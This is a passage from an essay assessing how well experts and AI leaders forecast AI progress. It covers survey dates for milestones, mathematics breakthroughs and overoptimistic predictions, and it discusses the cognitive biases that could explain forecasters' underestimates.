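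Some respondents even gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker winner. Three judges agreed that it met ESPAI's poker milestone, yet the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach it in 2027. They gave 2025 for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and writing simple Python code, both of which AI had done in 2021. Grace and colleagues kept such tasks on ESPAI's list, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them, so that rounds could be compared.

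Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't include tasks that had already been done. Alexander checks this against the five tasks that hadn't been done when the survey closed but that ChatGPT achieved three months later. Respondents expected those to take between four and ten years. They had been asked when a leading laboratory could do each task within a year if it tried, so the correct answer was that it was already feasible.

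Grading these tasks takes judgment. Alexander counts speech transcription as achieved when scoring the 2016 respondents but as unachieved when scoring those from 2022. Some apparent failures may also be tasks that nobody tried hard to automate. Researchers in both rounds expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within a few years. It hadn't by 2023, but probably few laboratories considered that a priority.

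Grace and colleagues found that, of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer rounds and three had earlier ones. A recency effect should have made the dates earlier as AI improved.

Alexander suggests that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Someone who thinks a task is hard but possible may say "six years" in both 2016 and 2022. The predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys if everyone had done this, and not at all if everyone had kept their original dates. The median shift was three years. This habit made the 2016 answers look good because they happened to match the pace of progress in the following years, but by 2022 some of the same tasks were only months away.

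### Theorems and famous problems

Researchers' largest errors were in mathematics. ESPAI asked when AI would prove theorems good enough for top journals, and later rounds also asked when it would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

| ESPAI round | Theorems fit for top journals | Famous open problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2066 | |
| 2022 | 2037 | |
| 2023 | About 2045 | About 2050 |
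| 2024 | | About 2054 |

The first two dates are medians from Alexander's tables. The 2023 dates are based on the waits of 22 and 27 years that VentureBeat reported, and the last date is a median that Todd quotes. The theorem date seems to move later after 2022, which may be because the answers were combined differently.

Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The date that respondents gave in 2016 for publishable theorems was about 40 years too late. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, the date that respondents gave in 2024 for a famous problem was nearly 28 years too late, even though they made that forecast less than two years before the solution appeared.

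A median date far in the future still leaves some chance of an early success. Suppose someone in December 2024 thought the problem was equally likely to be solved in each year that it remained open, with a 50% chance of a solution by 2054. They would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 4%. That is low enough to suggest a misjudgment, especially since 1,580 researchers answered AI Impacts' survey in that round, two years after ChatGPT's launch. If publicity had made them overconfident about AI in general, it hadn't affected this forecast much.

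LEAP's experts came closer in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 was 60%. The experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Todd put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at only 7%. He says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advance. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

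Some mathematicians were surprised too. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected short comments after OpenAI announced a large set of results on 6 October. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, called Quasi-Riemann, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find that two of the solutions to very different problems used a technique from his own work. People who were unimpressed may have been less likely to write in, but the comments show that some specialists had not expected such results.

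### Forecasts that came too soon

Forecasters have also famously expected too much. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but it had none. AI researchers seem to have become more cautious about driving too. Grace and colleagues found that researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for the automation of truck drivers' work than those surveyed in 2016, though the 2023 dates were earlier than the 2022 dates.

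AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists prominent predictions and had settled five by September. One was correct, that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The four failures all expected too much:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
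- Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The website chooses the loudest predictions, so its failure rate of four in five is weak evidence about experts in general. People who run AI companies also have commercial reasons to promise a lot. Todd estimates that whatever they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

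The scenario *AI 2027* provides a more detailed record of optimistic forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. At 75%, a year's worth of predicted progress takes 16 months. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

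By November, one measure of progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's acceleration of research at Anthropic was five months ahead. They called this "very unexpected", although they had been among the forecasters who expected the fastest progress.

Older predictions were much further off. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970, another founder, Marvin Minsky, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Both men made their predictions during a period of early successes, and enthusiasm may well have misled them. The archive shows that people close to the research can be too optimistic, but not how often they are, because it contains only predictions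 that failed or are still open.

### What the scored questions leave out

Most of the evidence that experts expected too little comes from benchmarks, which can overstate progress in other work. A forecaster could therefore underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about how much useful work AI would do.

The record on practical effects is mixed. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. LEAP panelists typically expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Revenue exceeded almost every forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. Revenue depends on customers finding the systems useful, so the underestimates weren't confined to artificial tests.

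Grading only the milestones that have already happened can also make experts seem to have expected too little. Suppose experts name ten milestones and give each a 50% chance of happening within ten years. Five years later, three have happened. Someone who grades only those three will say that the experts expected far too little, though the other seven could still arrive late or never. The olympiad result has this weakness, because the question asked for a year and an early success settles it immediately. Questions with fixed dates, such as those on benchmark scores at the end of 2025, don't have this weakness.

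Many of the most important forecasts are also still unresolved. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he doesn't, that will be some evidence that the sceptics were right.

### Why people would expect too little

One likely cause is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by multiplication. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria studied it in 1975 by asking people to continue series of numbers. In one series, an imaginary pollution index rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each figure is about 2.7 times the previous one, so five years later the index would be

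148 × 2.7183⁵ ≈ 22,000

Often, two thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growth.

Todd made a related mistake. He writes that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months will expect 12% two years later, while one who keeps doubling the score will expect 64%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, so that method also fails eventually, but adding a fixed number of points can be badly wrong in the early stages.

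This bias should produce larger errors over longer periods, and the record loosely fits that pattern. The AI Digest group forecast one year ahead and was mostly close, while the tournament's participants forecast almost three years ahead and were far too low. The groups also differed in how optimistic they were about AI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of forecast length.

Underestimates may persist because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while people who had read that the British won said the account made a victory 57% likely. In a further experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as if they didn't know the result, and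 they still overestimated the probability they would have given it.

Hindsight bias can prevent people from correcting their next forecast, although it doesn't make the first one too low. A researcher who gave an AI breakthrough a 10% chance and remembers giving it 50% will see no reason to change their method. Written forecasts solve this problem, and Todd became more accurate after he compared his with the results.

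Another cause is that people may stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence after a machine has done it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium problem was a reason to panic. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each advance by saying that nobody ever doubted AI could do it, then name something else that would really impress them. Saying that nobody doubted it is also an example of hindsight bias.

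Discounting solved tasks would particularly affect estimates of fractional progress. Suppose human-level ability consists of 100 skills, and AI has mastered 30 in the twenty years since a researcher started work. The researcher has seen 30% of the distance covered, so at a constant pace the rest will take

20/0.30 − 20 ≈ 47 years

Suppose the researcher decides that 15 of those skills never required real intelligence and replaces them with 15 harder ones. The share falls to 15% and the estimated remaining time rises to 113 years, though AI has not changed. Following Hanson's instruction to judge a field as people saw it twenty years ago would prevent this.

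Revising the list is sometimes reasonable. Chess programs beat the world champion but could do little else, so it was sensible to conclude that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. Revision becomes a bias if people remove the tasks AI has done but never reconsider those it still fails. Aaronson gives examples of this habit but doesn't measure it, so it isn't clear how common it is among the researchers who answer surveys.

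### Can a recency effect survive these results?

The forecasting record shows only the sum of all the biases that experts share. Write the shared error as

b = r − u

where r is how far recent and vivid events push forecasts towards faster progress, and u is how far other errors pull them towards slower progress. If forecasts were too slow, u was larger than r. That refutes the claim that experts' errors, taken together, exaggerate the pace of AI, at least for benchmarks and mathematics since 2022. It doesn't show that r is zero.

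A recency effect could even cause some underestimates. Suppose a score has gone from 10% to 20% to 40% in successive years. Someone who expects the latest score to persist will predict 40%, someone who repeats the latest gain will predict 60%, and someone who repeats the latest rate of growth will predict 80%. All three rely entirely on the most recent data, but whether they predict too little or too much progress depends on which feature of the data they expect to continue.

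Some of the evidence even suggests that experts gave the recent pace too little weight. Their forecast for METR's time horizon implied slower growth than even the long-run average. Todd says that in early 2025 he often chose numbers halfway between the slower old trend and the faster new one, because he couldn't tell whether the acceleration would last. That was reasonable, but the faster trend continued, so a forecaster swayed by the latest results would have been more accurate.

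The balance could differ for other questions. Salience probably contributed to the AI Digest group's overestimate of public concern and may have contributed to early hopes for driverless cars. An experiment could measure r directly by having a random half of a panel read about the latest AI advances just before forecasting.

Until someone has measured both effects, correcting for salience alone could make forecasts worse. Suppose vivid news had raised a panel's median forecast for some benchmark from 30% to 40%, and the actual score was 90%. Removing the effect of the news would increase the error from 50 points to 60.
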